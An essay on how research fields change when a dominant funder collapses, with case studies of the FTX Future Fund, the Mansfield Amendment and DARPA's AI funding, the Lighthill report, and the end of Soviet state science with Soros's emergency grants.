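# How the sudden collapse of a dominant funder changes a research field

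## What a dominant funder does, and how it can fail

A dominant funder pays for so much of a research field that no other existing source could replace it within a year or two. It may be a government, a foundation or one rich person. The Soviet state paid for nearly all Soviet science, and the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, was for some years the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons policy. Such funding can last for decades, but sometimes it ends within days. In November 2022 the staff of the FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency exchange's grantmaking arm that had become a major funder of AI safety research, resigned together. They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022).

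A case like that one is a collapse because the funder fails or withdraws with little or no notice and leaves promised money unpaid. A funder that announces its departure and pays final grants over a year or more is making a planned exit.

Dependence on one patron is sometimes deliberate. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the US wartime research office, called for a federal science agency that would provide "stability of funds". Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, trace American universities' heavy reliance on federal money to that plan. Private giving has since grown alongside federal funding. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022), in *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, examined the tax forms of US non-profits for 2010 to 2019 and found that about $30 billion a year went to research institutions. That is close to what the National Institutes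 of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, distributes, though donors earmark only 30 to 40 per cent of their gifts to universities for research. The top 200 funders, 0.3 per cent of the total, gave 66 per cent of the money, but 200 is still a large number of funders. A single source comes to dominate mostly in small fields, because a foundation that would be a minor funder of cancer research can pay for half the people working on a neglected question.

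### What comes with the money

A funder also chooses questions. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) examined NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. It compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Scientists would change the direction of their work by 30 per cent only if they expected roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant pays. The journal version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), adds that targeted calls may still be worth the money because more productive scientists apply to them.

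If established scientists are this hard to redirect, a big funder probably shapes a field more by determining who can enter and stay than by changing what they study. Doctoral students have no earlier research direction to give up. Training posts are therefore a large part of what a dominant funder supplies, and they are also the first to go. Laboratory heads told Tham and colleagues that staff are the largest expense on a grant and often the first cut when money is tight. One lost a technician who had found another job by the time delayed funding arrived.

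The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each would change their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks. Long-term funding therefore seems to encourage risk-taking mainly among researchers who could keep their jobs if the funder left.

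A dominant funder's reputation may also attract other donors. Karlan and List (2020) tested this in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*. TechnoServe, an anti-poverty charity, wrote to 61,466 people who had never given to it and promised that a donor would add two dollars to every dollar they gave. Half the letters named the Gates Foundation as that donor and half left the donor anonymous. Naming the foundation raised the share of people who gave from 0.84 to 1.06 per cent, and revenue per letter from 31 to 44 cents. The effect was about five times larger among people who already gave to other poverty charities with Gates support, which fits the idea that donors treat the foundation's backing as a sign of quality. Karlan and List prefer that explanation but do not rule out that donors were responding to a celebrity name. The study tested households answering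 a letter, and professional grant-makers may be less influenced by the foundation's name.

Large grants can also drive other money away. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research paper, uses Canadian data to show that private giving fell by almost the full amount of government grants. Reduced fundraising by charities explains 64 per cent of the fall. But individuals who gave directly gave more, as expected if grants signal a charity's quality. So an organisation that loses its main funder may have a good reputation but have neglected its fundraising.

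### Power over whoever needs the resource

The standard account of such relationships is resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Its core idea, taken from the sociologist Richard Emerson, is that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. These resources are money or physical goods, information, and social legitimacy. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013), a review of the theory, points out that legitimacy matters mainly when the party that confers it also holds money or information. A dominant funder with expert staff holds all three kinds of resource.

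Two organizations can each have power over the other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body, while Fisher Body needed General Motors as its main customer. A foundation also needs grantees, but if ten groups apply for every grant, no single group has much bargaining power.

The theory predicts that organisations will adapt to the demands of whoever controls a scarce resource, and that they will also try to reduce their dependence. The least constraining way to do this is to find and keep alternative suppliers. Joining an association is slightly more constraining, and forming an alliance, giving the supplier a board seat or merging with it is more constraining still. Inside an organisation, influence goes to the people who best handle its most pressing dependence. Applied to a research field, this means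 that people who understand the main funder's preferences gain influence, and that this skill suddenly loses its value if the funder disappears.

Wry and colleagues also describe a 2004 study of how firms respond to shortages. Firms tended to look for new and broader ties when a shortage affected only them, but to deepen their ties with the crucial supplier when it affected their whole industry. If researchers behave the same way, those in a field that depends on one funder will draw closer to that funder just when they most need others.

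Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles that cite the 1978 book and found that 1,442 made no real use of its ideas and only 88 tested its arguments. The predictions did well in those tests, with mixed results only for boards of directors. Davis and Cobb are more critical of the early evidence because it compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the companies within them. Nearly all of this work concerns companies, so for research fields the theory is a decent guide to the direction of an effect but not to its size. The theory also describes control by a funder that is still present. It is less useful for understanding a sudden loss, though it implies that the lack of alternatives that gives a funder its power also makes its loss hard to repair.

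### Counting funders

A list of donors says little about dependence, because it gives a funder of 60 per cent and a funder of 5 per cent one line each. The effective number of funders corrects for this. If $s_i$ is each funder's share of the field's money, then

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, and competition authorities use the sum of squares to judge how concentrated a market is. $N$ equals the number of funders when they all give the same amount, and is smaller otherwise.

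If five funders have shares of 60, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent, the squares of those shares are 0.36, 0.0225, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.405. One divided by 0.405 is about 2.5, so the field is about as concentrated as a field with two and a half equal funders. The largest funder accounts for almost nine-tenths of the sum.

The effective number of funders can mislead if it is read without the field's total budget. Suppose the largest funder fails. The other four now hold 37.5, 25, 25 and 12.5 per cent of what remains, and the effective number rises to about 3.6 even though the field's budget has fallen by 60 per cent. The measure also treats funders as independent, which is wrong when their wealth depends on the same assets.

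To fill the gap, the four remaining funders would each have to give two and a half times as much as before. Shekhtman and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they would. The typical funder in their data gives a recipient the same amount after seven years as in the first year. Funders are also loyal. In the same data, 69 per cent of grant relationships repeat a year later, and nearly 90 per cent of those that have lasted seven years continue into an eighth. That loyalty doesn't help grantees whose funder has run out of money, and it means that most of the money they might ask other funders for already goes to regular recipients.

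### Four ways to lose a funder

A funder can go bankrupt, sometimes because its wealth was fraudulent. A state can collapse, which ends its research budget. A solvent government can end grants for political reasons. A funder can also announce in advance that it will leave the field. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual cases differ.

| Kind of loss | Notice | Promised money | Clawbacks | Stigma for recipients |
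|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency or fraud | Days, or none | Mostly lost | Yes | High after a fraud |
| Collapse of a state | Visible decline, then a sudden end | Lost, or worth little by the time it comes | No | Low |
| Political termination | Days to weeks | Stops mid-grant; courts may restore it | No | Depends on the onlooker's politics |
| Planned exit | A year or more | Paid | No | Low, unless other funders read the exit as a verdict on the field |

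A clawback is a legal demand by a bankrupt estate for the return of money already paid out. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the trustee who manages the estate can undo transfers from the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. The trustee can also undo a transfer without proving bad intent if the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value for it and was insolvent or nearly so. Grants are vulnerable to this second rule because the funder gets little in return.

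Congress wrote a narrow exception for charitable gifts. It applies only if the trustee does not allege intent to defraud. The donor must be a natural person, which excludes companies, and the gift must either stay within 15 per cent of the donor's gross annual income or match the donor's past practice. A research group that took a company's money in good faith may therefore have to stop spending money it already has. Its runway, the number of months it can operate on reserves and remaining income, then shrinks because it can no longer count on either the grants it expected or those it has already received.

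Political termination has a different legal form. US regulations let an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", to the extent the law allows (eCFR). The second Trump administration has ended billions of dollars' worth of grants, often because it said they did not fit its policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rule proposed in May would go further and let an agency end a grant whenever it judges this to be in its own interest. On 17 July 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled for a group of states that had challenged such terminations, the National Law Review reported. Congress has blocked the proposed rule until 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the American Institute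 of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule.

Grantees of a bankrupt donor learn fairly soon that the money is gone, but a government that cancels grants still has the money, and a judge or the next election may lead it to restore them. A laboratory that expects its grant to return may keep staff it cannot pay, or lose them while it waits.

### Agenda, talent and independence

Losing a dominant funder can change what a field studies, who works in it, and how freely they work.

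A field's agenda is the set of questions it works on and the methods it uses. Grants, projects and publications record it, so it can be compared before and after a funder leaves. Good evidence that the loss changed the agenda would be a topic that shrinks when its funder leaves while neighbouring topics with other funders do not. Myers's method, which measures how close a scientist's papers are to what the funder asked for, is a model for this. If a grant's influence normally fades in four to five years, as his result suggests, some drift away from the old funder's topics would have happened anyway, and only a faster or wider change would suggest that losing the funder was the cause.

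Tham and colleagues offer the best available measurement of who leaves when funding is interrupted, where they go and whether they still do research. They studied only R01 grants that the NIH renewed. The R01 is its standard grant for an independent biomedical laboratory, and the money came more than 30 days late in over 20 per cent of renewals. They used tax and census records to compare people in the interrupted laboratories with people in similar laboratories that had no gap. In laboratories with a single R01, an interruption raised the chance that a person had no US job by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40 per cent, and the effect lasted at least five years. The rise was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdocs, with no rise among faculty. About half of those pushed out of US employment appear to have left the country for good. People who stayed in US jobs earned 20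 per cent less than their peers in laboratories without an interruption.

In laboratories with more than one R01, the same interruption had no effect on employment or earnings. That contrast is strong evidence for keeping a second funder, at least for a single laboratory. Gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities fail to provide bridge funding (short-term money from another source) even for a month or two. The grant eventually came in all these cases, so the losses should be larger when it never does. The figures may not carry over to fields with few employers, because biomedical researchers have many other places to work.

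Independence, a field's ability to choose questions and publish findings against its funders' wishes, is the hardest to observe because a researcher who drops an awkward question leaves no trace. Indirect signs include the largest funder's share before and after the collapse, conditions on publication, seats on boards, and whether anyone has published something the funder disliked and kept the grant. Losing a patron may free a field, or it may drive organisations short of money to the next large donor on worse terms. Resource dependence theory suggests that the outcome depends on how many alternatives exist, and that several funders with conflicting wishes, though harder to manage, leave a field more freedom than one does.

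### Why the evidence is thin

Funders usually fail during wider upheavals, which makes the effects of their collapse hard to isolate. Bernard Madoff's fraud, which ruined several foundations, came to light in the middle of the 2008 financial crisis, and the Soviet research budget disappeared along with the Soviet economy. When researchers then leave a field, the cause may be the lost grants, the recession or the political upheaval. Tham and colleagues note a similar problem in studying funding delays, most of which affect everyone at once and so leave no comparison group. They could make a comparison because the NIH delayed funding to some laboratories and not others. When a whole field loses its main funder, no such comparison is available. The nearest substitute is to compare groups within the field that depended on the funder to different degrees, or to compare the field with a neighbouring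 one that went through the same recession but kept its funding.

Funding losses are also poorly recorded. An organisation that closes publishes no retrospective, and people who leave a field seldom answer surveys about it. Tham and colleagues could follow leavers only because US tax and census records cover everybody in the country. To trace those who moved abroad, they had to search for names on scientific papers. Histories of funding losses rely mostly on survivors, who found other money, so they probably understate the damage. A smaller bias runs the other way, because nobody has a reason to write about a loss that other funders covered within a few months.

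## US military money leaves basic research, and AI loses its patrons, 1969 to 1990

The US military's withdrawal from basic research around 1970 is better documented than most losses of a funder, because a senator asked government auditors to review the cancelled projects. It also affected several fields at once, and they fared very differently.

The military had become a patron of science partly by default. Congress took five years to create the civilian agency Vannevar Bush had called for, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had only $225,000 to spend in 1951. By then the Office of Naval Research had been paying university scientists since 1946, and the Air Force was starting to buy basic research on a wide scale. In 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972).

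These agencies sometimes funded research with no obvious military application. The Air Force, for example, began to support general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, heavily in 1956. Joshua Goldberg, a relativist, ran that funding from an Air Force base in Ohio, and Salisbury (2021), in *In Memoriam*, credits him with most of the field's financial support in the late 1950s and early 1960s. When Irwin Shapiro of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory needed a stronger radar transmitter to test relativity, the laboratory's director telephoned an Air Force general, asked for $500,000 and got it, as *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) recounts. But the money could not go to scientists in communist countries, which made it harder for relativists in London to visit their collaborators in Warsaw, according to *Controversies in the History of the Radiation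 Reaction problem in General Relativity*.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, while students were protesting against the Vietnam War and military research on their campuses, Congress barred spending money from the annual defence bill on any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, 1969). This section became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader.

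The strict wording covered only money authorised by that one Act, for the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 1970. In October 1970 Congress replaced it with a much looser test in *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which required only that the Secretary of Defense judge the research to have a "potential relationship" to a military function. This test also applied to later defence budgets, and Congress wrote it into the U.S. Code in 1988.

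The direct effect was small. *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, which Congress's auditors at the GAO sent to Mansfield in June 1970, reports that the armed services and defence agencies reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of those had 1970 funding, which totalled $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the money available for basic research. Most of it was already committed, so the services cancelled just $2.2 million of planned spending. But a single year's figure understates the loss, because the Air Force had already put nearly $19 million into 72 of its disqualified projects and would probably have kept funding many of them.

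The cuts were also very uneven. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, and the Navy gave up its programmes in fundamental and particle physics. The Navy also dropped a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit. Nobody had defined a "direct and apparent" relationship, and officials told GAO that almost any project could be made to look relevant with the right wording. Whether a project survived depended a good deal on who reviewed it. The Navy scientists closest to the work rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but their superiors raised the number to 47. In Air Force astronomy, a senior official reinstated 73 of 88 rejected projects because he saw uses for them in communications and surveillance.

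Agencies then went further than the law required. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported in July 1970 that the Defense Department was using the test to stop projects funded with money from earlier years, which section 203 did not cover. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, wrote in a statement printed in the magazine that the Air Force was cutting its research budget anyway, by far more than the value of the questionable projects, and used section 203 mainly to decide which programmes to cut. So much of what scientists blamed on Mansfield was probably an ordinary budget cut, with his amendment used to choose which projects lost money.

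### The laboratory that closed

Historians of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, often blame the amendment for the end of the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist, opened it in 1958. His group worked on self-organising systems and built artificial neurons and a machine that could count the objects in front of it by processing signals from many light sensors in parallel.

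Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* lists the laboratory's 25 grants, of which fifteen came from the Air Force and one each from the Navy and the Army. The list gives no amounts, but based on the number of grants, the effective number of funders over the laboratory's life was about 2.6. That figure overstates how varied the funding was by 1970, because the NSF's grants had ended in 1963 and the Public Health Service's in 1966. At the start of 1970 the laboratory had two grants from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and one from the federal Office of Education that ran out in August. The university contributed so little that even a secretary's salary had to come from research money.

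The standard explanation, which Umpleby gives in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, is too simple. In this account, military grantees now had to show how their research served a military mission, and the laboratory became ineligible because von Foerster said that research on cognition did not. But the Air Force gave von Foerster a new two-year grant in October 1970, almost a year after the amendment passed.

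In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller uses von Foerster's letters to trace the laboratory's crisis to the closure of the Air Force's Directorate of Information Sciences and the removal of Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, the two civilians there who had backed this kind of research. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who held a related contract at the University of Georgia, described how quickly the funding ended. The office had called to promise him a renewal with more money and at least one more position. On 6 January 1970, with three other people on the payroll, he learned by telegram that there had been no money since December.

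Von Foerster's laboratory declined more slowly. In July 1970 he was travelling to Washington almost every second week to look for money, and trying to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs before the following year. The logician Gotthard Günther lost his grant that August and moved most of his work to Hamburg. In February 1972 von Foerster applied unsuccessfully to a new NSF applied research programme for $917,841 over four years. Umpleby says that the people running the programme did not know the history of cybernetics research or how to continue it. By August 1972 the laboratory had one employee left, and von Foerster was paying her himself. The laboratory's last grant came from a small San Francisco foundation, which he had asked for $16,000. He retired in 1974 and the laboratory closed.

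The laboratory might have struggled in any case. Its work had shifted from machines towards the theory of knowledge, an odd fit for an electrical engineering department. Parents had protested about obscenity and drugs in a student catalogue from one of its courses, and von Foerster claimed that his head of department sighed audibly with relief at the news of his retirement. Other funders were in trouble too. NASA's Electronics Research Center, which had given the laboratory a grant in 1967, was hit by budget cuts in 1970. But the laboratory might have survived with one more committed funder, and its ideas did find an audience elsewhere. Family therapists in California adopted them, followed by management consultants and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Theoretical cybernetics mostly moved to Europe.

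### The fields that found another funder

Relativity research also lost its US military support but continued. *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016) dates the end of the Air Force's support to 1969, though the money ran out gradually, and the last paper from Robert Dicke's gravity group at Princeton to acknowledge Navy support appeared in 1972. American relativists then depended mainly on the NSF, another dominant funder but one that understood the subject. Richard Isaacson, who had once worked at the Air Force's relativity laboratory, came to run its gravitational physics programme. In West Germany, where some groups could also draw on outside support, the output of doctorates in relativity grew smoothly from 1960 to 1990.

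ARPA's materials laboratories had the easiest transition. From 1960 the agency had spent an average of $17 million a year on laboratories at 12 universities, where physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers worked together. Physics Today's *NSF may pick up ARPA's interdisciplinary laboratories* reported in February 1971 that ARPA wanted the NSF to take over most of this funding. ARPA would withdraw about $12.8 million a year and keep paying about $4 million, partly for buildings. Its spokesman said that the agency liked to plant a seed, water it and get out, and that a handover had been discussed for five or six years. He also cited a tight budget and Congress's wish, first expressed in the Mansfield Amendment, for the NSF to fund more basic research.

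The NSF took over ARPA's materials laboratories in 1972, after insisting on reviewing each one. This was a big commitment because the foundation was then spending only $11.6 million a year on materials science. An NSF official said it would drop any laboratory whose science it didn't like. The takeover also changed the agenda slightly. The NSF removed the word "interdisciplinary" from the laboratories' name, and *Data on US Materials Research Laboratories* takes this as a sign that the goal had become less important. Still, *From Materials Science to Nanotechnology* traces several later research centres at Cornell, including a national facility for very small structures, to people who started in the university's ARPA laboratory.

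The materials laboratories had several advantages over von Foerster. ARPA provided only 35 per cent of their support in 1969, and the rest of the Defense Department provided another 17 per cent, according to Physics Today's *Interdisciplinary laboratories*. The laboratories were also large, with 580 faculty members and 2,400 graduate students, so a closure would have hurt a dozen universities. And ARPA planned its exit and negotiated with its successor while it was still paying.

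I think having a new funder that recognised the work mattered most. In 1971 the NSF had asked Congress for extra money to pick up good projects that the military had dropped, so some bridge funding was available to everybody. Physicists and materials scientists could apply to programmes whose staff already understood their fields. Von Foerster was combining logic, biology, engineering and philosophy, and had to explain to each new office why this was a subject at all. This effect is hard to separate from merit, because materials researchers also had many more results that an outsider could appreciate. But relativity research also had little practical use to show, and it survived.

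### DARPA asks AI researchers for results

AI depended on the military even more than relativity had. From the early 1960s ARPA's computing office paid for most American AI research, and most of the money went to a few groups at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). MIT's Project MAC, which took in the university's AI group, started with $2.2 million in 1963. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran the office, preferred to pick good people and let them choose their own problems.

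ARPA's turn towards applications began before the Mansfield Amendment, although the amendment often gets the blame in popular histories for ending this arrangement. ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had already gone through every project in late 1967 and early 1968 to push the agency towards military work. According to the 1970 audit, ARPA reviewed 403 projects under section 203 and disqualified none. GAO thought ARPA had been lenient and questioned a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, but ARPA kept it. Section 203 only added a requirement that each project have a written statement of its military purpose.

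The pressure grew during the 1970s. DARPA stopped paying for SRI's mobile robot, Shakey, in 1972, and the group there moved on to other work, including a program that let naval officers question a database in ordinary English. George Heilmeier, an engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted researchers in every programme to explain what they were trying to do, what difference success would make and how anyone could check it. He pushed AI groups towards problems such as interpreting sonar signals and reading hand-sent Morse code. The emphasis shifted from open-ended work on general reasoning and robots towards image analysis and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

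DARPA's speech understanding programme met its targets but still lost its funding. DARPA spent about $15 million on it between 1971 and 1976, aiming for a system that could understand connected speech, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with less than 10 per cent error in meaning. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy achieved this with 1,011 words and about 5 per cent error. But it worked only because a restricted grammar left few possibilities for the next word, and it ran far slower than a person talks. DARPA had hoped for a system that could take orders from a pilot, and it did not fund a second phase. The programme ran its full five years, although some accounts say it was cancelled in 1974.

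Speech research continued where it had other funding. IBM had its own group, which treated speech recognition as a statistical problem. James and Janet Baker moved there from Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, before founding Dragon Systems in 1982. When DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s, statistical methods soon came to dominate its programme as well. The gap in military funding did less damage to speech research than it might have, because IBM had kept working on the problem for its own reasons.

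### The Lighthill report and British AI

Britain had a much smaller AI community, and its academic work depended mainly on one funder, the Science Research Council. In 1972 the council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess it. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and work on robots and general problem-solvers that might connect the two. Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling were worth supporting, though progress had been slower than hoped. He thought the attempt to connect them had failed.

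His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by searching through possible actions must consider $b^d$ sequences, where $b$ is the number of choices at each step and $d$ is the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. A method that worked in a toy world of a few blocks could therefore be useless in the real world, unless the programmer supplied a lot of knowledge about which choices to ignore.

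John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and were working on ways around it. He also complained that Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose, to study intelligence for its own sake rather than as a branch of engineering or biology. His complaint about the categories seems fair, but it doesn't answer the charge that the robots had disappointed, and Lighthill was right that more search would not fix them.

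The effects were worst at Edinburgh, the largest British centre, where Donald Michie's group had built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Robotics there shrank after 1973, and the university reorganised its AI groups and gave Michie a separate research unit. The work that did well afterwards needed less equipment: automated reasoning, language, and logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had helped found AI research at Edinburgh, went to Sussex, and Robert Kowalski, a pioneer of logic programming, went to Imperial College London. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh, struggled to find money for neural networks in Britain and left for California.

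Lighthill was only partly to blame for this. The Edinburgh group had been quarrelling for years before his inquiry. Jon Agar (2020), in *What Is Science For?*, also shows that the Science Research Council steered the supposedly independent inquiry at the start, so the report partly expressed doubts that the funder already had. Agar connects the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. A field with several patrons could have treated the report as one man's opinion, but British AI did not get a new patron until 1983, when the government, alarmed by Japan's plans for a new generation of computers, started the £350 million Alvey programme with industry.

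### The cuts to Strategic Computing

The same Japanese plans helped bring DARPA's money back to AI. In 1983 the agency announced Strategic Computing, a program that was expected to cost about $600 million over its first five years and ended up costing about $1 billion over ten. DARPA promised three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It expected faster chips, parallel computers and better AI software to arrive in time to make all three possible.

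By 1987, DARPA's self-driving vehicle could follow an empty road, but it was slow and prone to errors caused by shadows. That year Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, took over the agency's computing office. He regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming, and thought DARPA should spend its money on technologies that were about to take off. He cut AI funding sharply. Parallel computing did well under him, as did neural networks, which DARPA began to fund again at the end of the decade. The self-driving work also survived on a smaller scale at Carnegie Mellon, where Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a van in 1989.

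Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002), in their history *Strategic Computing*, attribute much of the programme's failure to the difficulty of connecting its parts. Money was also tighter after Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985. AI companies were in trouble for separate reasons. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987 as ordinary workstations caught up with them.

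### Cuts or broken promises

Researchers disagree about whether politics or disappointing results caused the "AI winters", the slumps of the mid-1970s and late 1980s. If politics was the main cause, AI should have suffered along with other basic research, regardless of its results. That describes relativity research in 1970 better than AI, which the Mansfield review left untouched. The later cuts fell mostly on work that some people had found disappointing: British robotics in 1973, speech research in 1976 and expert systems in 1987.

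At the American AI association's conference in 1984, while budgets were still rising, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that inflated expectations would lead to a crash. Hans Moravec, a roboticist trained at Stanford, later traced the inflated expectations to proposals sent to DARPA. Researchers had promised too much in their first proposals, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next ones.

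But disappointment does not explain the size of the cuts. Harpy met its written target, and DARPA stopped funding the work anyway because it had hoped for more than the contract required. Thomas Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, disputes that American AI shrank at all in the 1970s, pointing out that membership of its professional group kept growing. If he is right, later writers mistook a hard decade at a few famous laboratories for the history of the whole field.

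Funders probably lost patience because AI researchers had not delivered what they promised. Because so much of the funding came from DARPA, Schwartz alone could change the direction of American AI within about two years of taking office. He may have been right about expert systems, but there was no other funder of DARPA's size to support the work he rejected.

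## The end of Soviet state science and the grants that replaced part of it, 1991 to the 2000s

Soviet scientists depended on a single funder even more than American AI researchers depended on DARPA. According to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002), the state budget supplied about 97 per cent of the money for Soviet science at the end of the 1980s. That gives an effective number of funders of about 1.06, close to the minimum of 1, regardless of who paid the other 3 per cent.

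### One budget for everyone

The Soviet Union had about 1.7 million researchers, most of them in institutes that belonged to the industrial and defence ministries. The military took about three-quarters of all research resources. Universities mainly taught. The Academy of Sciences, a network of several hundred institutes, employed only about an eighth of the country's researchers but did 64 per cent of its basic research.

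Party and science leaders in Moscow set research directions in five-year plans. Each institute then received a block grant, a lump sum for the whole institute. Scientists could not apply for grants of their own, and there was no system of peer review for proposals. Institute directors controlled the budget, which gave them enormous power. According to *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the system worked fairly well where the people in charge were talented, as in theoretical physics and mathematics, and badly where they were second-rate, as in biology for much of the Soviet period.

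Soviet scientists had high status, relatively good pay and jobs that seemed permanent, and they had no reason to learn how to raise money. When foreign foundations arrived in the 1990s, Russian researchers had to learn from them how to write grant proposals, among other skills.

### Fewer than half the staff remain

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and its central budget disappeared with it. The new Russian government regarded science as a luxury and feared striking miners and discontented soldiers much more than researchers holding protest meetings.

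Spending on civilian science fell from 1.03 per cent of Russia's gross national product in 1991 to 0.54 per cent in 1992 and 0.32 per cent in 1999. The economy was also shrinking, so spending fell even more in real terms. Dezhina and Graham estimate that federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold after 1990 and that spending from all sources fell about threefold. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the science budget fell tenfold between 1991 and 1999. The higher figure may include defence research, which was cut more than civilian research.

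Until 1999, the government did not deliver even these reduced budgets in full in any year. Institutes also faced much higher utility bills once the state stopped controlling prices. Directors spent what they had on wages, almost stopped buying equipment, let journal subscriptions lapse and rented out rooms. Science wages still fell to tenth among eleven branches of the economy, ahead of only culture and the arts. Some scientists told the economist Ina Ganguli that they had earned as little as $7 a month, she reports in a draft of *Saving Soviet Science* (2011).

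The number of people working in Russian research fell to 68 per cent of its 1990 level by 1993 and to 44 per cent by 1998. The true loss was probably greater, because many researchers stayed on an institute's staff list while earning their living elsewhere. Russians called them "ghost members". By one anecdotal estimate, only about a tenth of all researchers still worked full time in science.

Most people who left science stayed in Russia. The science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent emigrants a year from 1991 to 1996. Other estimates for 1993 to 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000 in total, depending partly on how people on long contracts abroad are counted. For every scientist who emigrated in the peak years of 1992 and 1993, about ten others are thought to have left science for another job in Russia.

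Emigration mattered out of proportion to the number of scientists who left, because many of the first to go were internationally known. About 70 per cent of those who left around 1990 continued in research abroad, but only 20 to 40 per cent of those who left in 1992 and 1993 did. So a good deal of the "brain drain" that worried Western governments consisted of people who left science as well as the country.

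The departures also left fewer researchers in mid-career. Between 1994 and 1998, the share of Russian researchers in their thirties fell from 24 to 18 per cent. Senior scientists often encouraged the departures. In one survey of 500 Moscow researchers, half of the older generation thought young scientists should go abroad to work for a time, and only 21 per cent thought they should try to make a career in Russia.

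### Five hundred dollars each

The first foreign help was improvised. In 1992 the American Astronomical Society collected $55,000 from its members for colleagues in the former Soviet Union, and the American Physical Society eventually gave 2,600 small grants worth $1.3 million. No bank could transfer the money at first, so visiting scientists carried cash into the country and handed it out at conferences.

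On 9 December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million over two years on scientists in the former Soviet Union. Physics Today reported that he described his new International Science Foundation as a "Noah's ark". He also wanted to change how Soviet science worked by giving money to individuals on merit, rather than to senior scientists who would pass it down to their juniors, according to The Scientist's *Noted Researchers Laud Donation To Russian Science*.

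Soros wanted the first payments to go out quickly, which left no time to review proposals, so the foundation used a simple rule. Scientists qualified for a $500 emergency grant if they had published at least three papers since 1988, either in international journals or in one of about a hundred leading Soviet ones. They also had to declare that they intended to spend most of 1993 on research, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had not worked abroad for more than three months of that year. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money, and nobody checked how they spent it. The whole process took four months.

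For most recipients, $500 was roughly a year's salary. The foundation gave a further $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to divide among their research teams. It chose these scientists by a formula that scored each applicant's three best papers by how often other scientists cited the journals they appeared in.

Larger research grants followed, this time with peer review. More than 200 American and European scientists helped judge the proposals, and the foundation planned to spend $45 million to $50 million on about 900 of them, according to Webb in *Societies Aid in Large Scale Effort to Support Russian Science*.

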